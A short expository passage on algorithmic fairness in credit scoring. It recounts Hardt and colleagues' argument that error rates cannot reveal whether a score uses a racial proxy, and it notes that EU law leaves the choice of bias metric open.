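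Disparate treatment remains illegal for every kind of loan, but error rates are weak evidence of it. Hardt and colleagues prove this by comparing two imaginary credit scores. One combines an applicant's financial record with a marker of race, such as the language spoken at home. The other uses only wealth, which differs between racial groups. They choose the numbers so that scores, outcomes and races have exactly the same joint distribution under both. The two scores therefore have identical error rates, and no test based only on these three variables can identify which one uses a marker of race, so an investigator would have to examine what goes into the score.

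Alcarva notes that European regulators treat AI credit scoring as a high-risk application, and lenders there have to consider both the AI Act and data protection law. Neither law specifies how to measure bias, so a lender could compare groups by approval rate, accuracy or wrongful denial rate, and each comparison could lead to a different conclusion about the same loans.
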